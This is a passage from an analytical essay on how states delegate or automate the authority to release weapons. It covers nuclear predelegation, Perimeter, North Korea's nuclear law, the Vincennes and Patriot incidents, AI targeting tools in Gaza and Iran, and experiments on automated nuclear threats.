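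Vadim Orlov, a signals-intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo prepared. According to Orlov, the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, helped calm Savitsky. In Arkhipov's account, published by the National Security Archive in 2022, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that Savitsky had ordered a nuclear launch.

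The accounts also conflict about the rules. In a popular version, three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused, which would have made them a small council. Orlov describes an argument, which is weaker evidence of a formal vote. Orders reportedly left the decision to use the torpedo to Moscow, but Ketov recalled an admiral telling the captains before they sailed that they could use it if an attack broke open the hull. If Ketov was right, Savitsky had a form of predelegated authority, but its condition had not been met. Otherwise he was able to fire the torpedo but had no authority to do so.

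### Four premises for delegation

The argument for delegating release authority has four premises:

1. An attack could kill the leaders or cut them off.
2. Some subordinates would survive, with weapons they could use.
3. Those subordinates would act as the leaders would have wanted.
4. The adversary knows this, and therefore gains nothing by attacking the leaders.

The first three are enough to justify delegation as a means of retaliating, but deterrence also needs the fourth.

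There is good evidence that leaders are vulnerable. On 28 February 2026, in the opening attack of the war, Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with the defence minister, the leader of the armed forces and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military organisation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) gives an Israeli count of more than 250 other senior officials killed in the following month. An attack can also isolate a commander without killing anyone, as the daily failures of Felt's communications show.

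Whether subordinates would survive an attack depends on where they are. A submarine captain at sea is hard to find, but a general in a known headquarters may be on the same target list as the president. Spreading authority among more people makes it more likely that someone survives to retaliate, but also that someone fires wrongly. If an attack has a 90% chance of killing each holder, the chance that at least one survives is 10% with one holder and about 65% with ten. If each holder also has a 1% chance of firing wrongly during the crisis, the chance of at least one wrongful release rises from 1% to almost 10%. These figures are invented and treat the holders as independent, but they show why the number of holders that best protects against decapitation is unlikely to be the best for preventing error.

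The third premise is the hardest to test in peacetime. Burr writes that Eisenhower had great confidence that his commanders would stay within their instructions. Yet General LeMay was prepared to strike on his own reading of Soviet preparations, and Felt passed his authority down. Even a loyal officer may not know what the leader would want. If he is instructed to retaliate after a nuclear attack, he has to work out who attacked, whether one explosion was an accident, and whether the war has already ended.

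Ellsberg's criticism concerns the fourth premise. He thought the most legitimate purpose of predelegation was to assure the Soviet Union that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Yet the US government kept the arrangement secret, and a threat cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. The arrangement became public only in the early 1980s.

The secrecy was political in part, because Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies who learned of the instructions would try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their territory, or even expel American forces. Secret predelegation could also have had some military value once a war had begun. The United States planned to use thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons against Soviet bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*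 (2010), and these weapons could destroy bombers whether or not the Soviets knew about predelegation. Soviet planners may also have guessed that some commanders could act alone. But secrecy did not reduce the danger of misuse, and it gave up most of the deterrence that might have justified predelegation.

Britain publicises the existence of its letters of last resort but keeps their contents secret. An adversary therefore knows that destroying London might not prevent retaliation, while the prime minister can still use the letters to forbid it.

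### When a state delegates

Many states keep nuclear weapons under central control in peacetime and plan to loosen that control in a crisis. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, calls this conditional control. Like Narang, he classifies states by when subordinates gain the ability to fire: in peacetime under delegative control, early in a crisis under conditional control, and late in a crisis under assertive control.

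A conditional state stores warheads apart from their missiles or aircraft and may also use code locks. When a crisis begins, it quickly assembles the weapons and gives field commanders the ability to use them. Arceneaux explains this choice by two main threats. A nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces makes it useful to threaten early nuclear use, and a domestic threat to the regime, such as a coup or rebellion, gives leaders a reason to keep the weapons out of other people's hands.

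| Nearby, conventionally superior enemy? | Serious domestic threat to the regime? | Arceneaux's prediction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Delegative control | Accident or unauthorised use |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional control | Unintended escalation |
| No | Yes | Assertive control | Decapitation |
| No | No | Depends on how much autonomy the military has | Depends on the outcome |

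Cold War France enabled its First Army to use tactical nuclear weapons so that even a limited Soviet advance would risk a nuclear response. Pakistan faces a larger Indian army across its border and has a history of military coups, so the theory suggests conditional control.

A weakness of conditional control is that the change happens when everyone is already afraid. An enemy who sees crews fitting warheads to missiles may mistake a precaution for preparation to attack, and strike first. Military officers gain influence over nuclear operations just as political leaders most need to keep their choices open. An AI adviser that recommends dispersing the weapons could therefore make war more likely, even if its designers had forbidden it to recommend firing them.

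Arceneaux gives great weight to an invading army in his theory and treats the risk of decapitation mainly as a drawback of assertive control. Precise long-range strikes might give a state a reason to delegate even when no enemy army is near. His evidence concerns nuclear weapons, so applying the theory to non-nuclear missiles and drones extends it beyond that evidence.

### Mission command and rules of engagement

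Conventional forces routinely distribute release authority because no government could approve every shot. Western armies often do so through mission command, which leaves the choice of means to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues trace it back about 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has made it its overarching philosophy of command, though members apply it differently. Subordinates can use it only if they know the commander's intent, meaning the operation's purpose, its method and the situation it should produce.

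Rules of engagement state whom forces may attack, in what circumstances and with what weapons, and which decisions a senior officer must approve. A patrol under fire can usually shoot back at once, but a planned air strike may need approval from higher levels as the expected number of civilian deaths rises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders had to ask the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. *The New York Times* reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them.

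A country in a coalition may have a "red card", the right to keep its forces out of a strike that would break its own rules. The decision to strike is then something like a council's, although if one country refuses, another ally may be able to carry out the strike instead.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, had authority to fire in self-defence. A year earlier, the frigate *Stark* had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, and 37 of its crew had died. After that, the US Navy stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

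Rogers was already fighting Iranian gunboats when his crew detected an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. One operator associated it with the signal of an Iranian F-14 fighter. Crew members then reported that it was descending towards the ship. The aircraft did not answer their radio warnings, and Rogers fired about seven minutes after it took off.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those reports with the ship's recordings. The airliner had been climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. Kahn and colleagues state that the combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, which somewhat overstates the system's role. The system had data pointing to a civilian aircraft, but the crew had to interpret it, and under stress they took it as evidence of an attack.

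Rogers had also told his superior, the commander of the American task force in the region, that he intended to fire. The superior agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. This second approval added little protection because the superior depended on information from the *Vincennes*. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given the information and time he had. The commander of the nearby frigate *Sides* later wrote that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat. Both commanders were authorised to fire and had the same warning, but only Rogers fired, and distributed release requires only one holder to decide to do so.

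### Approving targets in Gaza

In planned strikes, a computer can influence the decision by supplying targets faster than officers can examine them. The most detailed account is *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), for which Yuval Abraham of the magazine *+972* interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and that had, at one point, marked as many as 37,000 people.

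According to the officers, staff checked several hundred of these names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed wide use of the list without requiring officers to examine the data behind each name. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. If 10% of the full list was wrong, the system had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. This rough estimate comes from a sample and does not show how many of them Israel attacked.

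The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. No public record settles the dispute. Both accounts include a human decision, so the important disagreement is about how much checking went into it.

The rules on who could approve a strike had changed too. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers attack thousands of lower-ranking fighters and lesser military sites, and endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had continued to act lawfully. Israel had therefore accepted more civilian deaths per strike, let more officers approve strikes and given them longer target lists. The software alone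 can't explain the result, and a careful officer with 20 seconds could have done little to improve it.

### Maven and the war against Iran

The figures on the American Maven Smart System cover speed more than review. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that took about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

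Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Later versions may be much better. Recognising a tank is a narrower task than deciding whether to attack it. Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that a human checked each step that involved AI. She added that a system that recommended weapons and the order of attack had frequently done worse than people in an exercise.

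American forces used such tools on a larger scale in the war against Iran. *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that AI reduced some tasks from hours or days to seconds. His forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average does not measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and had selected some targets beforehand.

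On that first day an American missile hit the elementary school in Minab. Preliminary findings from the US military's investigation indicate that planners had used data about nine years old, from when the building was part of a neighbouring military compound. The RUSI commentary attributes the error to the faster process, which it says removed the time when somebody would have checked the data's age. That explanation is plausible but unproven. Slower planners have also chosen the wrong building because of old data, and the public findings do not show that AI selected the school. Requiring somebody to confirm how recent the data is before anyone approves a target would help in either case.

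### Opposite effects on local authority

AI can strengthen distributed release by giving a local commander information that once existed only at headquarters. It could give a ship's captain an independent summary of an aircraft's altitude, transponder code and scheduled route, and mark any conflicts between them. On the *Vincennes*, an alert that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted what the crew were telling Rogers. Hepworth and colleagues think the growing amount of battlefield data is already pushing militaries towards decentralised command, because one headquarters cannot deal with it all.

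The same data can also let headquarters take decisions back. A general who sees live video and an AI system's ranking of targets may be tempted to direct a single patrol. The writer P. W. Singer called such officers "tactical generals". This arrangement works only while headquarters can communicate with the patrol. If an enemy jams the link, a lieutenant who has spent months asking for permission must exercise judgement he has had no chance to practise.

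The RUSI commentary favours settling more decisions centrally before an operation begins. Its example is the June 2025 American raid on Iran's nuclear sites, for which specialists matched and checked weapons and targets before seven bombers carried out the plan. The crews had no predelegated authority to choose targets. This method suits attacks on a few fixed sites that planners have watched for years but, as the commentary concedes, not a war in which targets move.

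If all holders use the same AI adviser, one error can reach all of them. The same is true of a council's members, but under distributed release only one holder has to act on the error. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft task, West Point cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following AI advice when it was wrong. If ten commanders received the same wrong recommendation to fire and each independently had that chance of following it, the chance that at least one would fire would be 1 − 0.917¹⁰, or about 58%. The true rate could be far lower, because a real order to fire is much graver than classifying a picture, but even a 1% chance per commander would give an almost 10% chance that at least one would fire.

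A software update is a matter of release policy because giving all commanders the same new model at once may change every commander's judgement without changing anyone's authority. Introducing the model in stages and giving commanders a local sensor that does not feed the shared system would limit the damage, but neither would help much if every commander had the same bad map.

### What the killing of Iran's leaders shows

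If AI makes leaders easier to find and kill, their governments have a stronger reason to delegate authority before a war begins. Israel's campaign against Iran is the clearest test so far. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a classified AI platform searched large amounts of intercepted data for clues to leaders' movements. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026) describes hacked traffic cameras and algorithms that identified where bodyguards lived, when they worked and whom they protected.

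AI only partly explains Khamenei's death. The Irish Times also reports that the CIA had a human source who could confirm the meeting at which he died. Khamenei had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not reach, but he met his advisers above ground, where a less capable intelligence service might also have found him. Israeli officials could not explain why he took that risk after months of American military preparations.

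Iran's forces continued to fight after losing him. The Revolutionary Guards had prepared what they call a "mosaic defence", under which each of the 31 provinces has its own headquarters and chain of command. Each provincial force also has its own weapons and intelligence, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026). Reuters' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* (2026) cites an interview in which the deputy defence minister said officers had also named successors three ranks down. Naming successors allows authority to pass down, while the provincial commanders' standing instructions are closer to predelegation.

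But Iran's decision to decentralise cannot have been a response to AI targeting in 2026. The Soufan Center dates the doctrine to 2005, and RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* dates the resulting reorganisation to about 2009. Iranian planners had watched American forces defeat Iraq's centralised army in 2003, and those forces were then on both sides of Iran. Arceneaux would expect a nuclear-armed state that faces a powerful army nearby and fears unrest at home to choose conditional control.

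More recent attacks may have reinforced the policy. In June 2025 Israel killed several of the Guards' leaders, in one case redirecting a missile as its target moved from an office to an apartment. Reuters reports that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before February 2026 because they expected more such attacks. This is consistent with AI-assisted strikes on leaders encouraging delegation, but no source separates the effect of AI from that of aircraft, spies and previous wars.

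Iran seems to have lost some control by distributing authority. On 1 March drones struck the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. One hit a building where foreign workers lived and injured a person, The Jerusalem Post reported. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the attack was "not our choice", according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). He said isolated units were following general instructions given in advance.

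Araghchi had a reason to say so even if Tehran had ordered the attack, because blaming a local unit could protect relations with Oman. Days later, Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile and Azerbaijan accused Iran of a drone attack. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Outsiders could not tell whether any of these incidents resulted from an order, a local decision or a navigation error. A country attacked this way has to decide how to respond without knowing whether the other government intended the attack, and it would be far less able to wait after a nuclear explosion than after a drone strike.

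The evidence that faster intelligence led the attacker to delegate is clearer. On 18 March the Israeli defence minister, Israel Katz, announced that he and the prime minister had authorised the military to kill any senior Iranian official it could locate "without the need for additional approval", as EWN's *Israel says killed Iran intel chief, tells military to hunt down officials* (2026) reports. A senior official told Ynet that such intelligence required action within minutes, too soon to wait for politicians. By contrast, killing Khamenei had been a political decision. Israeli doctrine still required two senior officers to confirm independently that a target was at the location, but this check did not cover whether his death would serve any purpose.

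Usher (2026), in *Killing Khamenei*, argues from Katz's order that having to seek approval for each killing is itself a restraint, and that without it such killings become routine. He separately objects to the killing of Ali Larijani, a senior Iranian official who was indirectly negotiating with Washington, arguing that the law of war forbids targeting negotiators. The two points are connected because an officer with a list of approved targets has little reason to ask whether one of them may be needed to end the war.

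Killing Iran's leaders did not produce a quick victory either. Stoil (2026) concludes that it may have paralysed the country temporarily but did not bring down the government. At the end of April, Reuters' *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026) reported that Iran no longer had a single undisputed leader, which may have hardened its position in talks. If an attacker forces authority downward, there may be nobody left who can order all the surviving commanders to stop.

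Other governments may copy Iran. Open Forum's *The rest of the snake*, an Australian opinion article, predicts that China and North Korea will consider decentralising their command. For nuclear weapons this has yet to happen, and a ruler who fears his own generals may be unwilling to take the risk. He could instead seek a way to guarantee retaliation that depends less on their loyalty, as Soviet designers did with Perimeter, a system for relaying a launch order after the leadership had been destroyed.

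## Automated release: a policy armed in advance

A ruler who doubts his generals' loyalty could turn to automated release, in which the last human act is to arm a policy that triggers the weapon when a set condition is met. Even a landmine qualifies, because the soldier who buried it made the last decision and a footstep meets the condition. A drone that finds its own way to a target does not qualify if an operator must approve before it fires.

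A system can fall under automated release even if someone can interrupt it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a person "on the loop" as someone who can stop an automated action, though the weapon can choose or attack a target without their input. If that person hesitates, the weapon fires, so the attack requires no human decision after the weapon is armed.

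An order that leaves a lot to machines is harder to classify. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, imagines a president who approves one strike option and lets autonomous weapons already in the region find the targets. The president has released the weapons himself, and the machines choose targets within his order. If they could also start new strikes as the war developed, he would have armed a policy in advance. Vaddi's fellow guest Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons but thinks AI might make some of the later ones.

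### Automatic defences on ships and on land

Navies have used automated release for decades. The American Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that destroys missiles just before they hit a ship. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it searches for, tracks and fires at objects whose speed and course match its settings. The larger Aegis system also has an automatic mode. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, but Captain Rogers gave the order to fire himself.

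Crews accept this because a missile skimming the sea may give them only about a minute's warning. The system fires only under narrow conditions, the target usually has nobody aboard, and the crew can switch it off. Mistakes still happen. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released clouds of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on the nearby frigate *Jarrett*, set to acquire targets automatically, locked on to the strips and fired a burst that hit the *Missouri*. The Department of Defense later recorded the incident in a report on the depleted uranium in the gun's ammunition.

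The American Patriot system, a ground-based defense against missiles and aircraft, made deadlier mistakes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computer classifies each radar track by features such as speed, height and path, then recommends firing or fires by itself, depending on the mode.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because programmers had written them to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide. The battery's crew checked for the Tornado's identification signal but received none, probably because its equipment had failed. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and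 they had about a minute to decide.

Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given little attention to recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

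Ten days later a Patriot battery misidentified an American F/A-18 Hornet as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes that officers had ordered the launchers from standby to ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and nobody involved seems to have understood that it would do so without further human action.

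In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It found problems with identifying friendly aircraft, sharing data between units, and largely automatic operation that relied on crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

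More control might have saved the Hornet, but control is not always enough. The crew that fired at the Tornado made the decision themselves, but they relied on a classification that they had neither the time nor the training to question.

### Two accounts of Perimeter

Perimeter, which people in the West often call Dead Hand, entered Soviet service in 1985. Soviet planners feared that accurate American submarine missiles could destroy the leadership within minutes. The most widely accepted account, which Schwartz and Horowitz give in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) and which one of the system's developers, Valery Yarynich, described in more detail to *Wired* in 2009, runs as follows:

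1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If they register one, the system checks its communication links to the leadership.
4. If a link still works and no further signs of attack follow for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down.
5. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
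6. Those officers can launch command rockets, which broadcast orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they fly over the country.

In the fully automatic account, the system launches the command rockets itself. General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch of all missiles even if every commander were dead. Bruce Blair described a similar chain to *The New York Times* in 1993, though he later called the system semi-automatic.

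Other Soviet officials told the same interviewers that Moscow had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it. General Andrian Danilevich said the leadership thought it was too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missile design, said the chief of the General Staff turned it down on the advice of Korobushin himself.

If the automatic account is right, Perimeter is automated release, and the last human decision is made by the official who switches it on. If the bunker account is right, it is distributed release with an automatic handover. The machine passes authority to the officers when a set condition is met, and they decide whether to fire. This resembles Eisenhower's predelegation, except that sensors, rather than a commander, determine whether the condition has been met.

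The bunker account has better support, including from a developer. But officers sealed underground might know little beyond what the system showed them, and they would have trained to launch on its signal. They could still refuse, whereas a fully automatic system would leave no one in a position to do so. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still worked. Outsiders do not know how the current version divides the task between software and people.

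### North Korea's promise of automatic retaliation

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 reaffirmed Kim Jong Un's sole authority over nuclear weapons. It also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, an analysis for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, adds that the same article establishes a national body for decisions on nuclear use. The article therefore combines sole authority, a decision-making group around the ruler and an automatic response.

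"Automatically" could mean a launch by a machine or by officers with standing orders. APLN takes the article to describe an automated retaliation system. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, reads it as automation at lower levels of authority. The analyst Ankit Panda suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that Kim Jong Un might designate a senior official to authorise strikes if an enemy killed him. No public evidence shows that North Korea has connected sensors to its missiles.

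The condition is also much looser than Perimeter's. The Soviet system required a nuclear explosion and broken communications, whereas the North Korean law requires only that an attack put the command system in danger. A cyberattack or a conventional bomb near a bunker might qualify. Vague wording may deter more kinds of attack, but somebody would have to translate it into a condition that a sensor can measure or an officer can recognise.

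In May 2026 ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* reported that a constitutional revision in March had formalised automatic retaliation. The wording it cited closely matches the 2022 law, so the article may have presented an old rule as new. North Korea published the revised constitution in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) and *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) both describe it as strengthening Kim's own authority.

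| System | Last human act | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The crew switch it on | Automated release, which the crew can interrupt |
| Patriot and the Tornado | The crew fire | Distributed release, guided by a machine's classification |
| Patriot and the Hornet | Officers make the launchers ready | Automated release |
| Perimeter, automatic account | An official switches it on | Automated release |
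| Perimeter, bunker account | Duty officers launch the command rockets | Distributed release |
| North Korean law, if it means a machine | Someone arms the plan | Automated release |
| North Korean law, on Panda's reading | A designated official orders the strike | Sole authority that passes to a successor |

### What Petrov's judgement shows

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning centre received satellite reports of one American missile launch and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he did not report the warning up the chain of command, but Petrov told interviewers that he telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

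Petrov told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that the ground radars had detected nothing. He could therefore consider whether the warning made sense as an attack and whether the satellite system was reliable. An automated policy can make these checks only if its designers thought of them beforehand.

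A good rule could also have prevented a launch that night by requiring radar confirmation or more than five missiles. But requiring more than five missiles would prevent a response even to a real attack by five missiles aimed at the leadership.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars even if he had reported the warning as real, so it is unknown whether he prevented a war. His case is also weak evidence of how reliable duty officers are. People remember him because he was right, but the crew of the *Vincennes* also judged a warning for themselves and were wrong. A fair comparison between people and machines would require counting how often each accepts a false warning and how often each rejects a real one. The second count is impossible for nuclear warnings because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack.

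### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, proposed in a 2019 article that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their case in *Out of the Loop* (2025), hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones shorten the time to respond, so an attacker might hope to cripple American command before anyone could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin argue that an automated system would remove that hope. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) opposes automation but agrees that there is less time to respond. It estimates that hypersonic weapons cut the decision window from between 15 and 30 minutes to under ten.

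The argument for automated release covers two different kinds of system. A system like Perimeter waits until it detects nuclear explosions. These are strong evidence of an attack, but waiting for them means losing any missiles they destroy. A system that fires before the attack lands could use those missiles, but it has to act on satellite and radar warnings, which have produced false alarms. Short warning times are a reason to prefer the system that fires earlier, but a state that fears only the loss of its leadership can use one that waits.

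Yarynich offered another reason for Perimeter. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. He would feel less pressure to launch on warning, which could make a wrongful release less likely. This is perhaps the best argument for automation, but it applies equally to a system in which officers in the bunker make the final decision, provided the leader trusts them to fire.

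Under predelegation, retaliation still depends on a survivor's willingness to carry it out, and full automation removes that dependence. A survivor may refuse out of cowardice or confusion, or because he thinks killing millions of people after his country's destruction serves no purpose. Whether removing the possibility of refusal is a benefit depends on whether one wants the retaliation itself or only the threat of it.

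AI Frontiers argues that no leader would give up the most important decision of his life. This is persuasive for a living leader in office, but weaker after his death, when he has no decision left to give up. Kim's law fits this distinction, since it keeps him in personal control for as long as his command system survives. Still, few specialists want automated release. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, even a speaker who favoured AI across almost the whole nuclear command system made an exception for automated release.

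### The commitment argument

Automation might also make a threat more believable. If two states can destroy each other, a state that carries out a nuclear threat invites its own destruction, so its adversary may doubt the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling described two ways to make such threats work anyway. One is to give up the choice, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. The other is to create a risk that neither side fully controls. In Schelling's example, two climbers are tied together. Neither is likely to jump, but one can move closer to the edge and raise the chance that both will fall.

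An automated system would not hold back from suicidal retaliation unless its programmers designed it to. It could also misfire, and that risk gives the adversary a reason to end the crisis quickly.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people respond this way. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Putin keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

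The first study, in September 2023, divided 800 British adults between the two versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and removed a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, showed both versions in random order to 117 Members of Parliament.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
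|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% either way |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; 26% and 28% |

In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat under Putin's control. Even so, 42% to 47% supported defying it, depending on the version. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia or their support for military spending and nuclear disarmament.

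Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down but did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst case. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would be a better excuse to offer voters. The study cannot show which explanation is right, and a difference of nine percentage points among 117 people amounts to about ten MPs.

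*Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, also compared both threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Relative to that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control reduced MPs' support for defiance by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and an automated threat reduced it by 0.56. About 70% of the automated threat's effect therefore came from making the nuclear threat explicit, which any leader can do without an automated system.

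Lowther and McGiffin propose automation to deter an attack on the United States, whereas the experiment gives it to an invader. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), emphasise the danger that a system built for defence could later be used to back up a conquest.

### An armed machine with an off switch

The respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but a real adversary would have to guess. A government could demonstrate the system or announce it publicly and in private messages, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. However, a demonstration would only prove that the system can work, and an adversary could still doubt that anyone had armed it. Letting foreign inspectors examine the software might convince them, but it would also help them defeat the system.

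The leader has good reasons to want an off switch. The warning might be false, the adversary might agree to withdraw, or a lone pilot might have crossed the red line by mistake. But if the adversary knows about the switch, it can expect the leader to use it, and the threat again depends on the leader's resolve.

A simple calculation shows how much is lost. Let $p$ be the chance the adversary gives to the system being armed, and $m$ the chance that an armed system fires if the adversary crosses the line. Let $s$ be the chance that the leader switches it off first, and $h$ the chance that he would order a strike himself if the system were not armed. If a leader who switches it off does not then order a strike, the adversary should put the chance of a strike at

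$$p(1-s)m + (1-p)h.$$

Suppose $m$ is 95%, $h$ is 10% and the adversary thinks it 30% likely that the system is armed. With no off switch, the adversary would put the chance of a strike at about 36%. If the adversary expects the leader to use an off switch 80% of the time, that estimate falls to about 13%, barely above the 10% that the leader could threaten without a machine. These numbers are invented, but the two requirements do conflict, because the features that make the system safer for its owner also make the threat easier to doubt.

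Secrecy also weakens the threat, as Ellsberg complained about Eisenhower's predelegation. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, which makes little sense if the system was meant as a threat but is compatible with Yarynich's claim that it was meant to calm Soviet leaders.

Russia has since become more willing to talk about Dead Hand. In the summer of 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in an online dispute with Donald Trump, who responded that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Trump did not back down, but one exchange on social media is hardly a test of Schelling's theory.

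### The adviser before and after arming

Under the other structures, an AI adviser's output goes to a person who can reject it, but under automated release this is possible only before arming. The adviser might help officials choose the sensors, set thresholds and run simulations. It could also search for non-hostile events that would meet the release conditions, such as an earthquake that also cuts a communications cable. Officials would have months to check its suggestions, far longer than a president has during an alert.

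When an AI system writes release conditions, their quality depends on the data officials give it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* cites an American intelligence review which found that officials had given the program selected data that tended to confirm their fears. The program's bias contributed to a nuclear scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. An AI system that wrote release conditions from such data would build the officials' fears into the policy.

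Once someone arms the policy, the system's classification determines whether the weapon fires. If it labels a radar track as an attack, no one has to accept the label before release. An official who asks a language model the same question twice may notice that the answers differ, but an armed system would act on the first answer.

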